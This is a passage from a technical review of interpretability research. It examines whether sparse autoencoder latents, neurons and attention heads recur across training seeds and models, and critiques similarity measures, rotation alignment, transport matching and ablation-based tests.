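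They trained five networks from different seeds for each experiment, using VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and plotted the score by layer for several values of ε. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where filters have few parameters and so can vary less, and sometimes near the output, where accurate networks must produce similar outputs. The ImageNet networks were less accurate, and even their last layers did not match.

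A year earlier, Raghu and colleagues had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from SVCCA, after finding important directions shared by networks from different initialisations. Both results can be true of the same layers. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons share 25 directions, which account for 80% of each neuron's variance, and each layer's other 75 directions are private. CCA gives 25 perfect correlations, and linear CKA is 0.98 if the variance is evenly spread within each set of directions. But neither network can reproduce the private 20% of variance in the other's neurons, which leaves an error of √0.2, or 0.447, for each neuron. The maximum match is therefore empty at ε = 0.44 and contains every neuron at ε = 0.45.

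The error ε also limits what we can infer about single neurons from a low score. Two neurons whose responses have a cosine of c match on their own once ε reaches √(1 − c²), which is about 0.31 for a cosine of 0.95 and 0.71 for a cosine of 0.7. A score near zero at ε = 0.3 therefore means almost no neuron has a counterpart with a cosine above 0.95, but many could still have one at 0.7.

Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, those that do not break down into smaller ones. Even in layers near the input and output, few simple matches were small, so the similarity there is between large groups of neurons and rarely between individual ones. Two untrained networks showed some similarity too, so a score above zero is not by itself evidence of shared learning. Wang and colleagues end by asking whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong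 measure.

### Unstable latents in a recurring subspace

SAEs trained on the same network avoid part of this problem, because their decoder directions lie in the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues used this to study the 10% of latents that almost never reappear in another SAE for GPT-2. If the decoder directions of these unstable latents occupy the same region in every SAE, the seed may determine only how the SAE divides that region into latents.

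They first measured how many dimensions the latents occupy. For a set of decoder directions with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σσ.

The effective rank equals the number of directions if the singular values are all equal, and is smaller if a few are much larger than the rest. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. Larger sets tend to have a higher effective rank, so the researchers drew samples of equal size from each group.

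| Latents that reappear in | Effective rank / 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of other runs | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

Unstable latents thus occupy a smaller region than stable ones, though 450 to 500 dimensions is still well over half the space.

The second test checks whether the region is the same across seeds. The researchers took the top r singular directions of the unstable latents in SAE a, projected the unstable latents of SAE s onto them, and computed the share of squared length that survives,

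‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖².

The top r directions of SAE s itself give the best possible value, and the directions from SAE a did almost as well. The chance level for this test is high, since 500 of 768 dimensions capture 65% of the squared length of a random direction on average. The test also doesn't show that the region is specific to unstable latents, because directions that matter to every SAE for this network could give a similar result.

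Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder directions alone, then applied it to another SAE. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it found with the share of its "unstable" labels that were right, was nearly the same in both. The score levelled off at 0.73 for latents that never reappear and 0.67 for those that reappear in at most 10% of runs. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in a recognisable part of the space that recurs even though the individual latents rarely or never do.

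The researchers then built artificial data to test whether a shared low-dimensional region is enough to make latents unstable. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in generic directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation vector was the sum of 8 features. In TopK SAEs trained from different seeds, latents for the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched the planted features poorly. These less stable latents still spanned subspaces that were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

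Differences in the artificial SAEs' axes within the same plane can't fully explain a rate as low as 0.25, at least if the usual threshold of 0.7 applies. At that threshold, a latent matches any other within 46°, so three latents spaced evenly around the plane would cover 76% of the directions in it. Many of the learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane or cluster within it.

The planted features could still be partly recovered. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, and added that latent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE has the other features right, this sum is the missing planted feature. Clustering these vectors and using the cluster centres as new decoder directions brought the latents much closer to the planted features. However, the procedure requires knowing how many such features exist,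 and retraining the encoder around the new directions didn't improve reconstruction. The researchers also note that their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Rotating one network onto another

Comparing SAEs across separately trained networks first requires aligning the networks' activations. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the paper behind the LessWrong post on Pythia-70M, McCann (2026) applied an SAE trained on one network to another's activations, with and without an orthogonal Procrustes rotation. The networks were nine Pythia-70M models and small two-layer transformers trained to track nested brackets. In one group of the small transformers, all seeds shared frozen input and output weights, while in another they shared no weights.

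The table gives explained variance, which is negative when the SAE does worse than always predicting the mean activation. The ranges cover different layers or pairs of networks.

| Networks compared | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket models, shared input and output weights | Negative in every internal layer | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Bracket models, nothing shared | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
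| Pythia-70M, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70M, steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run | −0.86 | 0.73 |

One of McCann's controls makes the recovery less informative than it looks. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket models' activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this to show that, without rotation, the SAE reconstructs another network's activations worse than it reconstructs the noise. But the noise contains no learned features, so most of the recovered score could come from matching the covariance. A rotation that only aligned the two networks' high-variance directions might do nearly as well.

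Comparing individual latents gives better evidence. McCann ran the same SAE on both networks' activations and correlated each latent's activity across the two. On Pythia, the mean correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 without rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. Each latent is compared only with itself, so no search for a best match inflates these percentages. Some features therefore carry over along with the geometry, but far fewer than an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99 might suggest. On the bracket models with shared weights, the mean correlation after rotation was between 0.27 and 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 within one network.

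McCann also found that the fitted rotations look like uniformly random ones. On Pythia, their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and the theoretical value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512), or 32.00. Their eigenvalues are also distributed like those of random rotations. The nearest permutation of the coordinates was only 7% closer to the fitted rotation than the identity was, so the rotation isn't just a permutation, and matching single coordinates of the residual stream would not work. These results don't show that the networks share features, because a Procrustes fit between two sets of unrelated, evenly spread noise would also produce a random-looking rotation.

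A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so a good test would fit it on some inputs and score it on others. McCann doesn't report such a test, or a second fit with one network's inputs shuffled, which would show how much of the recovery depends on a real correspondence between inputs.

The decoder directions are also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any alignment, McCann found that decoder directions from different Pythia seeds had a mean best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the networks used randomly rotated versions of the same features, the figure should be near the chance level of about 0.16 for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. The encoders and decoders belong to the same activation space and should rotate together, which conflicts with McCann's argument that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated space. The SAEs may have started from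 the same random weights and moved little during training, as can happen when a study changes the network's seed but not the autoencoder's. The high cosine would then reflect those starting weights instead of anything the networks had learned.

*Features of SAEs are universal* defines two features as the same if some rotation matches the two networks' residual spaces. This definition is useful only if the same rotation has to work for all features, since any single direction can be rotated onto any other.

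### When neurons carry mixtures of features

Rotation is only one way networks can arrange the same features differently. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* derives how superposition affects unit matching. Let Z hold the activities of F uncorrelated features with equal variance, and let the neurons of the two networks be the columns of ZA and ZB, where each column of A and B has length 1. The matrix of correlations between the two networks' neurons is then AᵀB.

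If a neuron in one network carries a single feature and its best match in another network carries an equal mixture of three, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. If the neurons in one network combine features in the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while those in the other use (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best correlation is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the recurrence fraction is zero in both cases, although the networks represent the same features.

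Unlike a rotation, superposition can also lower whole-space scores. Suppose two networks each represent the same 64 features with 32 neurons, and each network's neurons span a random 32-dimensional part of the feature space. The expected linear CKA between the networks, before any nonlinearity, is 32/64 = 0.5. With 8 neurons, it is 0.125. So a score that ignores rotation can be too strict as well as too permissive.

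If the features are sparse enough and the mixtures sufficiently distinct, an ideal method can recover the features from either network, and one-to-one matching of the recovered features then gives a score of 1. To test how close real SAEs come to this, the researchers trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to reconstruct 64 sparse features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for features that both networks represented, almost no neuron in one had a counterpart above 0.5 in the other. They then trained an SAE on each network and compared the SAEs' latents instead of the neurons. The soft matching score rose sharply with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 with 32. It fell with 8 neurons, probably because each network had room for only a few features and the two represented different ones.

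The true features are known in this experiment, so the higher score reflects shared features that neuron matching had missed. The scores also rose in the deep layers of image classifiers trained from different seeds, where the true features are unknown. The SAE's own seed complicates this second result, because even two SAEs trained on the same network share only part of their latents.

### Pairing latents before comparing spaces

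Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, combined the two approaches. They paired latents from different language models' SAEs by how strongly their activations correlated, filtered the pairs, and applied SVCCA and RSA to the remaining latents. Each row of the matrix is a latent here, rather than an input as in the earlier examples. The latents have to be paired first because both measures require matrices whose rows correspond.

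Filtering can change the result drastically. RSA compares distances between pairs of latents, so if 30% of the latents have a true counterpart, only 9% of the pairs consist of two such latents. Suppose the distances within those pairs correlate at 0.9 between the dictionaries, all other distances are unrelated, and the spread is the same throughout. RSA is then about 0.08 over all latents and 0.9 over the 30% that pass the filter. The second figure describes how the recurring latents relate to each other, but not how many recur.

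Filtering also leaves fewer rows, which raises the CCA score expected by chance. With 512 evenly spread dimensions, two unrelated dictionaries have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.05 for 10,000 pairs of latents and 0.51 for 1,000. A baseline that randomly re-pairs the same filtered latents corrects for the smaller number of rows, but not for the choice of which latents to keep.

The RSA score can also be well above chance when the pairing is only roughly right. If a latent for Canadian cities is paired with one for Canadian provinces, and latents for other topics are paired just as loosely, the distances between topics will still agree. RSA would then show that the dictionaries have a similar layout of topics, even if few individual latents have an exact counterpart.

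### Unstable heads and a stable residual stream

A transformer's attention heads determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (ICML 2026) compares heads across seeds in 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. The researchers trained 50 models for each configuration with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and 5 for each with 12. To compare two models, they flattened each head's table of attention weights into a vector, computed cosines between heads for 100 prompts, and took each head's best match in the same layer of the other model. In one 8-layer model, the average best-match cosine was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The deeper models typically showed this dip in the middle layers.

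The residual stream, to which the heads add their outputs, was consistently more stable than the heads. This can happen because the next layer receives the sum of those outputs. If two heads in one model write a and b, and two heads in another model each write (a + b)/2, the sums are the same even though no head has a counterpart. The finding therefore fits the idea that the same computation recurs across seeds but is divided differently among the heads.

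However, the researchers measured heads by the best cosine and the residual stream by CKA, and the two scales aren't comparable. Attention weights are never negative, so their cosines start well above zero. If two heads both put half their attention on the first token and half on different tokens, the cosine for that row of attention weights is already 0.5. CKA's chance level depends on how many rows the 100 prompts supply. With variance spread evenly over 768 dimensions, it is 0.88 with one row per prompt and 0.13 with 50 rows per prompt.

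The depth profile is easier to interpret because it uses one measure throughout, but it too has an alternative explanation. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble other heads in their own layer, so good matches are easier to find for them than for the more distinct heads in the middle layers. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because the first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads agree there. If two heads always attend to a single token and agree only on the first, their cosine similarity is 0.2 for a 5-token prompt and 0.02 for a 50-token prompt.

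Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable across seeds and hardly changed those models' prediction quality. It had no major effect on the CKA of the residual stream. One possible explanation is that the sum of the heads' outputs was already the same across seeds, and only the division among heads became more regular. Another is that CKA was too coarse to detect the change. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure the heads and the residual stream on a common scale.

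### Another basis or a permissive score

The idea that a mechanism recurs in another basis is most plausible where the network has no preferred axes. The residual stream comes close to this, because rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights can leave the output unchanged. A low recurrence fraction for its coordinates is therefore not evidence against a shared mechanism. Rotating the inputs to a ReLU, however, changes what the next layer receives, as the 45° example showed, so a poor match between neurons after a ReLU needs another explanation, such as superposition or duplicated units.

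Whether whole-space scores are too permissive depends on their use. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, RSA and linear CKA separated families of vision models slightly better than soft matching did, while linear regression, which is more flexible, did worse. RSA had a silhouette score of 0.56 and soft matching 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean models are closer to their own family than to others. So a measure can ignore rotation, as linear CKA does, and still distinguish kinds of network. But whole-space scores are too permissive as evidence that particular features recur, since McCann's noise control and the layers with 20% private variance both score above 0.9.

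To show that features recur in another basis, researchers need a single alignment that works for many features at once, on inputs not used to fit it, and clearly better than it works for noise with the same covariance. The experiments on small networks with planted features come closest to this standard, because the researchers could check their results against the features they had planted. For SAEs trained on one network, the transferable classifier makes a shared region very likely, but it is uncertain how much of the instability comes only from the choice of axes. For separately trained language models, the correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 on Pythia support partial recurrence but fall well short of showing that the two networks have the same features up to a rotation.

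## Tests that compare what matched features do

Two matched latents have similar directions or similar activity, but removing one may not change the model's output in the same way as removing the other. If the effects differ, a finding about the effect of removing one latent will not carry over to another seed.

### Direction, activity and effect

Suvorikova and colleagues define three similarities between latents j and k from two SAEs for the same layer. Let a(x) be the layer's activation vector on input x, hⱼ(x) the activity of latent j, and dⱼ its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Let F be the rest of the network, from this layer to the output. Removing latent j then changes the output by

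eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x)).

| Similarity | Compares | Formula, with E for the average over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Directions | dⱼ·dₖ |
| Activation | Activity on the same inputs | E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²]) |
| Causal | Changes in the output | E[eⱼ·eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² · E‖eₖ‖²) |

All three are cosines. Activation similarity runs from 0 to 1, because activity is never negative and the formula does not subtract averages.

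Decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other. Suppose the activations on four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times a direction g. Two latents both have the direction g, but one has the activities (1, 2, 0, 0) and the other has (0, 0, 3, 4). Together they reconstruct every input exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together. Now suppose the activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has the direction g₁ and the other has g₂, and both have the activities (1, 2, 3, 4). They also reconstruct every input exactly, but their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

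Causal similarity depends on both, and also on F. If the removed contribution is small, the change in the output is approximately −hⱼ(x)Jdⱼ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each activation. If J is the same for every input, the inner product of two such effects is hⱼhₖ(Jdⱼ·Jdₖ). Averaging and normalising gives

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

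Two latents with an activation similarity of 0.5 therefore can't have a causal similarity above 0.5, whatever their directions. Decoder similarity doesn't limit causal similarity in this way, because J can change the angle between directions. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let the latents point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v. Their decoder similarity is 0.98. If the later layers remove the part along u, only the parts along v affect the output, so removing one latent changes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other. Perpendicular latents can also have identical effects, if J maps both directions to the same change.

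In a real network, J varies with the input, so the upper limit comes from activation similarity weighted toward inputs on which the output responds strongly.

### Partial matches

A latent can also share only part of its work with a counterpart. To measure this, Suvorikova and colleagues use a transport plan like the one in soft matching, but they replace equal weights with each latent's average squared activity, which they call its energy. A latent that contributes much to the reconstruction has more mass to place than one that is rarely or weakly active. The plan P minimises

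Σ P(j, k) · 2(1 − activation similarity of j and k) + ε · (penalty for concentrated plans),

subject to every latent in both SAEs placing or receiving exactly its share of the total energy. The penalty, whose strength is ε, favours spreading mass over many partners and makes the plan unique.

Their example comes from SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. A latent from one seed and a latent from another both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigns 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. The second must therefore have about 1.8 times the energy of the first, and other latents account for the remaining 45% of its mass. A matching rule would record a single pair and miss this difference. Equal-weight soft matching would also miss it, because it reduces to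 one-to-one assignment when the dictionaries are the same size.

A process called absorption produces partial matches. Suppose one SAE has a latent for place names and another for "Paris". In a second SAE, the place-name latent does not fire on "Paris", and the "Paris" latent adds what both latents add there in the first SAE. If "Paris" accounts for 20% of the energy of the first SAE's place-name latent, that latent has an activation similarity of √0.8, or 0.89, with the second SAE's place-name latent and √0.2, or 0.45, with that SAE's "Paris" latent. The two "Paris" latents have a similarity of 1. Best matching at a threshold of 0.7 therefore counts both of the first SAE's latents as recurring. In an idealised model with only these latents, the plan sends 20% of the first place-name latent's mass to the second SAE's "Paris" latent as ε approaches zero.

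Training with a penalty on total activity can favour absorption. If both contributions to "Paris" have size 1, two separate latents add 2 to the penalty, while one combined latent gives the same reconstruction but adds √2, or about 1.41.

Absorption also shows that latents with similar activity can have different effects. Suppose the place-name contribution on "Paris" is twice as large as the specific one, and equal amounts of the two have equal and opposite effects on later layers. Removing the specific latent then has exactly the opposite effect to removing the combined latent, even though their activation similarity is 1.

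The penalty can itself create apparent partial matches. When an SAE is compared with itself, all the mass should stay on identical latents. For TinyStories-1M, 99.8% stays there at the ε used in the "mom" and "dad" example, so the penalty can't explain much of that result. With ε three times as large, only 69% stays. For Pythia-160M, only 28% to 29% stays even at the smaller ε, so a low transported fraction in that model is weak evidence about whether a latent has a counterpart.

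Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the activation vectors on which it is most active, weighted by its activity. They then compare two latents by the optimal transport distance between their weighted collections of vectors, so two latents can be close without being active on the same token. With cosine distance between activation vectors, the latents with activities (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4) would have a distance of zero, because all their inputs point along g. Cao and colleagues designed the method to match latents across layers, not seeds.

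### One set of autoencoders under several measures

Suvorikova and colleagues also applied existing measures to their TinyStories-1M SAEs. They trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same data, each with 64 latents in 64 dimensions and 16 latents active per token. They compared all ten pairs on stories about families and stories about animals. The last row of the table shows their transport cost without the penalty, converted into an average similarity.

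| Measure | Family stories | Animal stories |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, one-to-one mean | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Decoder, nearest-neighbour mean | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Decoder, share of latents at 0.7 or above | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Activation, one-to-one mean | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Activation, nearest-neighbour mean | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| Activation, share of latents at 0.7 or above | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Pearson correlation, one-to-one mean | 0.476 | 0.477 |
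| Activation, energy-weighted mean | 0.644 | 0.654 |

The matching rule makes little difference here. Changing it moves the mean decoder similarity from 0.408 to 0.435, and both values are above the chance level of about 0.3. Comparing latents by activity instead of direction raises the share that score above 0.7 from 1.1% to about 30%.

That jump overstates the agreement, because 0.7 is easier to reach on the activation scale. Two unrelated latents that are each active at constant strength on a random half of the tokens have an activation similarity of 0.5 but a Pearson correlation of zero. In the table, using Pearson correlation instead lowers the one-to-one mean from 0.57 to 0.48. The two scales therefore need different thresholds, or at least separate chance baselines.

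The energy-weighted mean is higher than the equal-weighted mean, so the latents that supply most of the energy agree better than the rest. Larger models show the same pattern. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the latents that supplied the last 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost.

Activation scores depend on the evaluation texts, unlike decoder scores. Mean activation similarity barely differs between family and animal stories, but the share above 0.7 differs by 2.2 percentage points, presumably because many latents lie near that threshold. In energy-weighted transport with ε at 0.30, the transport cost is 2.6% higher on the family stories than on the animal stories. Suvorikova and colleagues attribute 64% of that difference to changes in how much energy each latent carries and 36% to changes in the similarities themselves. The cost is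 higher on the family stories for all 190 pairs of the 20 SAEs.

The direction of this effect doesn't generalise. With ten seeds and 3,072 latents, none of the three larger models showed a clear difference between the two topics. Individual matches can still change when the total doesn't. In these models, between 55 and 73 of 120 tested transport fractions differed significantly between topics at each dictionary size. A study that follows particular latents therefore needs to specify its texts more carefully than one that reports a single score for the dictionary.

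### Removing a latent and then its match

Suvorikova and colleagues caution that transported fractions don't establish equal effects on the output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Karl Li measured those effects directly in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. An image encoder divides a picture into patches, computes a vector for each patch, and refines them layer by layer.

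Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and found their partners in the other four by one-to-one assignment on decoder cosine. This gives 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution from every vector in the layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the output, δ. Li then restored the first latent, removed its partner instead, and recorded the change δ′. The pair passes the output test if, over 500 images that neither SAE trained on,

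Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25.

Unlike a cosine, this error takes size into account. A partner whose effect has the same direction as the original but half the size has an error of 0.25 and just passes. If the roles are reversed, the partner's effect is twice as large as the original and the error is 1, so whether a pair passes can depend on which feature is treated as the original. An effect of the same size as the original passes only if the cosine between them is at least 0.875.

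| Setting | Latents per SAE | Decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 | Pass the output test | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Every pair that passes has both cosines above 0.7, the threshold of Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, but only 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs above that threshold pass in the three settings. Counting by cosines would therefore overstate the number of interchangeable latents by 13% to 68%, depending on the setting.

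The shares also depend on the chosen bound of 0.25. At layer 6 of DINOv2, a bound of 0.1 gives 7.5% and a bound of 0.5 gives 16.3%. At layer 11 with 3,072 latents, the same bounds give 61.1% and 74.9%. The order of the three settings stays the same, and the shares vary more between settings than between bounds.

Part of the difference between settings comes from the SAEs. In a fourth setting, which Li used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 latents for layer 11 of DINOv2 had a pass rate of 41%. Halving the number of latents raised the rate to 70%. Using layer 6 with 6,144 latents lowered it to 12%, but the SAEs there were also much denser, with 552 latents active per vector. The number of pairs with both cosines above 0.7 also fell from 1,301 at layer 11 to 512 at layer 6, so most of the drop in the pass rate was present before the later layers could affect it.

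Some latents pass much more consistently than others. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents (8%) pass with their partners in all four other SAEs. Almost none would if each comparison had an independent 12% chance of passing. In the other two settings, 33% and 57.5% pass in all four. The reappearance rates of GPT-2's SAE latents are similarly uneven.

### How much the controls rule out

Li compared the matched pairs with three kinds of control. In the first, the second SAE kept its random initial decoder directions throughout training and learned only its encoder and constants. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In the second, the SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Li ran this control in two settings, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. In the third, Li kept the trained SAEs but exchanged partners among the sampled latents. None of 4,608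 exchanged pairs passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of 512 correctly matched pairs passed in the three settings.

The first and third controls are easy to beat. The best match among thousands of random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.13, so a partner from the first control removes almost none of what the original latent removes. In the third control, the exchanged partners usually have unrelated meanings. These controls show that unrelated latents rarely pass the test, but they don't show that a closely related wrong latent would fail it. A stricter control would use each latent's second-best match.

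Two checks on altered copies of the SAEs are more informative. Li first reordered a copy's latents and rescaled their weights so that every contribution stayed the same, and all 640 pairs passed. Li then made copies that kept the original decoder directions but swapped encoders between latents. All 640 pairs failed, even though each had a decoder cosine of 1. The second check is a version of this section's first example using trained SAEs, and it shows that decoder agreement alone does not predict a latent's effect.

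Li also tested whether several latents in the second SAE could together replace one in the first, as they should if a feature has split. A regression on all the second SAE's contributions raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. Among pairs with at least one cosine at or below 0.7, at most 11 more passed in any setting. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these encoders, at least if a fixed weighted sum of latents can reconstruct a split feature.

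### Predicting the effect at the layer

Running the later layers for every removal takes time, so Li also compared what two latents add at the layer itself. Applying the same error formula there gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the overall size of the partner's activity divided by that of the original. The product cρ is the causal similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues' formula gives when the output is the layer itself.

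If c and ρ are both 0.9 and the sizes are equal, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is too high to pass. With both at 0.95, the error is 0.195. With both at 0.7, it is 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 from removing nothing from the second SAE. Even with the best possible r, an error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87, so c and ρ must each be at least 0.87.

A decoder threshold of 0.7 is thus too low for a researcher who needs the same intervention to work in both SAEs. Li fitted thresholds to the development setting and got 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. The encoder threshold can be lower because encoder directions may differ along dimensions where the activations hardly vary, which has little effect on when the latent is active.

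| Setting | Wrong predictions from the two cosines | Wrong predictions from the layer error |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 57 of 2,560 | 34 of 2,560 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 66 of 2,560 | 23 of 2,560 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 86 of 2,560 | 34 of 2,560 |

The geometry predicts effects well once the thresholds are suitable. At layer 6, computing the layer error took an extra 0.010 seconds per pair, compared with 1.081 seconds for the output test. But later layers can magnify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and this disagreement persisted on 250 new images.

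These percentages describe image encoders, and the experiment doesn't show that they hold for language models. In a language model, removing a latent at one token can change the predictions for many later tokens, and small changes in activations may matter a lot for some words and hardly at all for others. The image SAEs also used a penalty on activity, whereas many of the language-model counts come from TopK SAEs. The image SAEs were trained on patches from only 4,000 images, about a million vectors repeated many times, and more varied data might raise the pass rate.

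An image encoder outputs a set of vectors rather than an answer, and the test counts every change in those vectors equally, whether or not a classifier would use it. Li repeated the measurement on the single summary vector that classifiers usually take as input, and 13% to 69% of pairs passed. An attempt to check whether passing latents keep the same meaning failed because labels for everyday objects described fewer than 10% of the sampled latents.

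### Recurrence without a detectable effect

A latent can recur across seeds without mattering to the behaviour under study. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, presented at ICML 2026, Fujisawa and Kondo compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version trained further on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They used crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on both models' activations at once, and selected features that belonged mainly to one model. These features are natural candidates for what the extra training changed.

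Fujisawa and Kondo removed selected features that had passed a test of reproducibility across crosscoder seeds. In 100 paired trials, they compared this with removing random features of matched size and found no detectable effect specific to the task.

A trial of this size could miss a modest effect. If each pair were one problem marked right or wrong, and the two removals gave different results on 20 of the 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points. The trial would then usually miss a real effect of three or four points.

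Their controls give a stronger reason for caution. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations from the original model, none of 12 crosscoders produced any one-sided features. When the two sides received that model's activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many one-sided features as in the real comparison, and these were similarly stable across seeds. They could not reflect a difference between models, because only one model was used. Recurrence across seeds can therefore result from the comparison's design.

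McCann reports a related mismatch between separately trained networks. In the small bracket-tracking transformers, at least 98% of latents in every pair of seeds had a decoder match above 0.5 at the late layers, and the mean best cosine was 0.89. But when predictions about the causal role of individual components were carried from one network to another, the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.7, which did not meet McCann's criterion. The cosines describe SAE latents, while the correlations concern parts of the network itself. The SAEs may also have shared their starting weights, as the Pythia results suggested, which would inflate the cosines.

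### Similar function without the same latents

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an October 2026 study, varied the amount of training data rather than the seed, and compared SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. To measure function, the researchers replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remained. A score of 1 means the model kept all of that ability, and 0 means it did as badly as when its activations were set to zero.

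The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The prediction scores are for the version with 80 active latents per token. A latent counts as shared if it meets Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| Training tokens | Prediction preserved | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Shared with the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 67% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 80% | 16.9% |
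| 50 million | 0.985 | 83% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | – | – |

At 5 million tokens, the SAE preserves prediction almost as well as the largest run does, though only one in 45 of its latents has a close counterpart in that run. As with attention heads, different sets of latents can add up to nearly the same total.

Some tests that remove selected latents also give similar results for both SAEs. One removes latents tied to a misleading cue, such as gender in a task about occupations, and measures whether a classifier stops relying on that cue. The smallest run scored 0.352 and the largest 0.354. This test selects latents separately from each SAE, so both can be equally useful without containing the same latents. Li's output test is stricter because it requires a particular latent's effect to reappear.

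The threshold also changes which type of SAE looks more reproducible. These are the shared latents for Qwen3-8B after 50 million tokens, when both cosines must reach the stated threshold.

| SAE type | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |

BatchTopK leads at 0.3 and 0.5, and ReLU leads at 0.7. Neither ranking shows which type has more latents with interchangeable effects, because neither cosine measures how latents activate on real text or how later layers respond to them.

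The runs in this study probably started from the same initial weights, because two of the three matched pairs of latents that the paper describes have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With unrelated starting weights and at least 16,000 latents, even one such coincidence would be very unlikely. A shared start should make the dictionaries more alike, so SAEs trained from different seeds on the same amounts of data might share even fewer latents.
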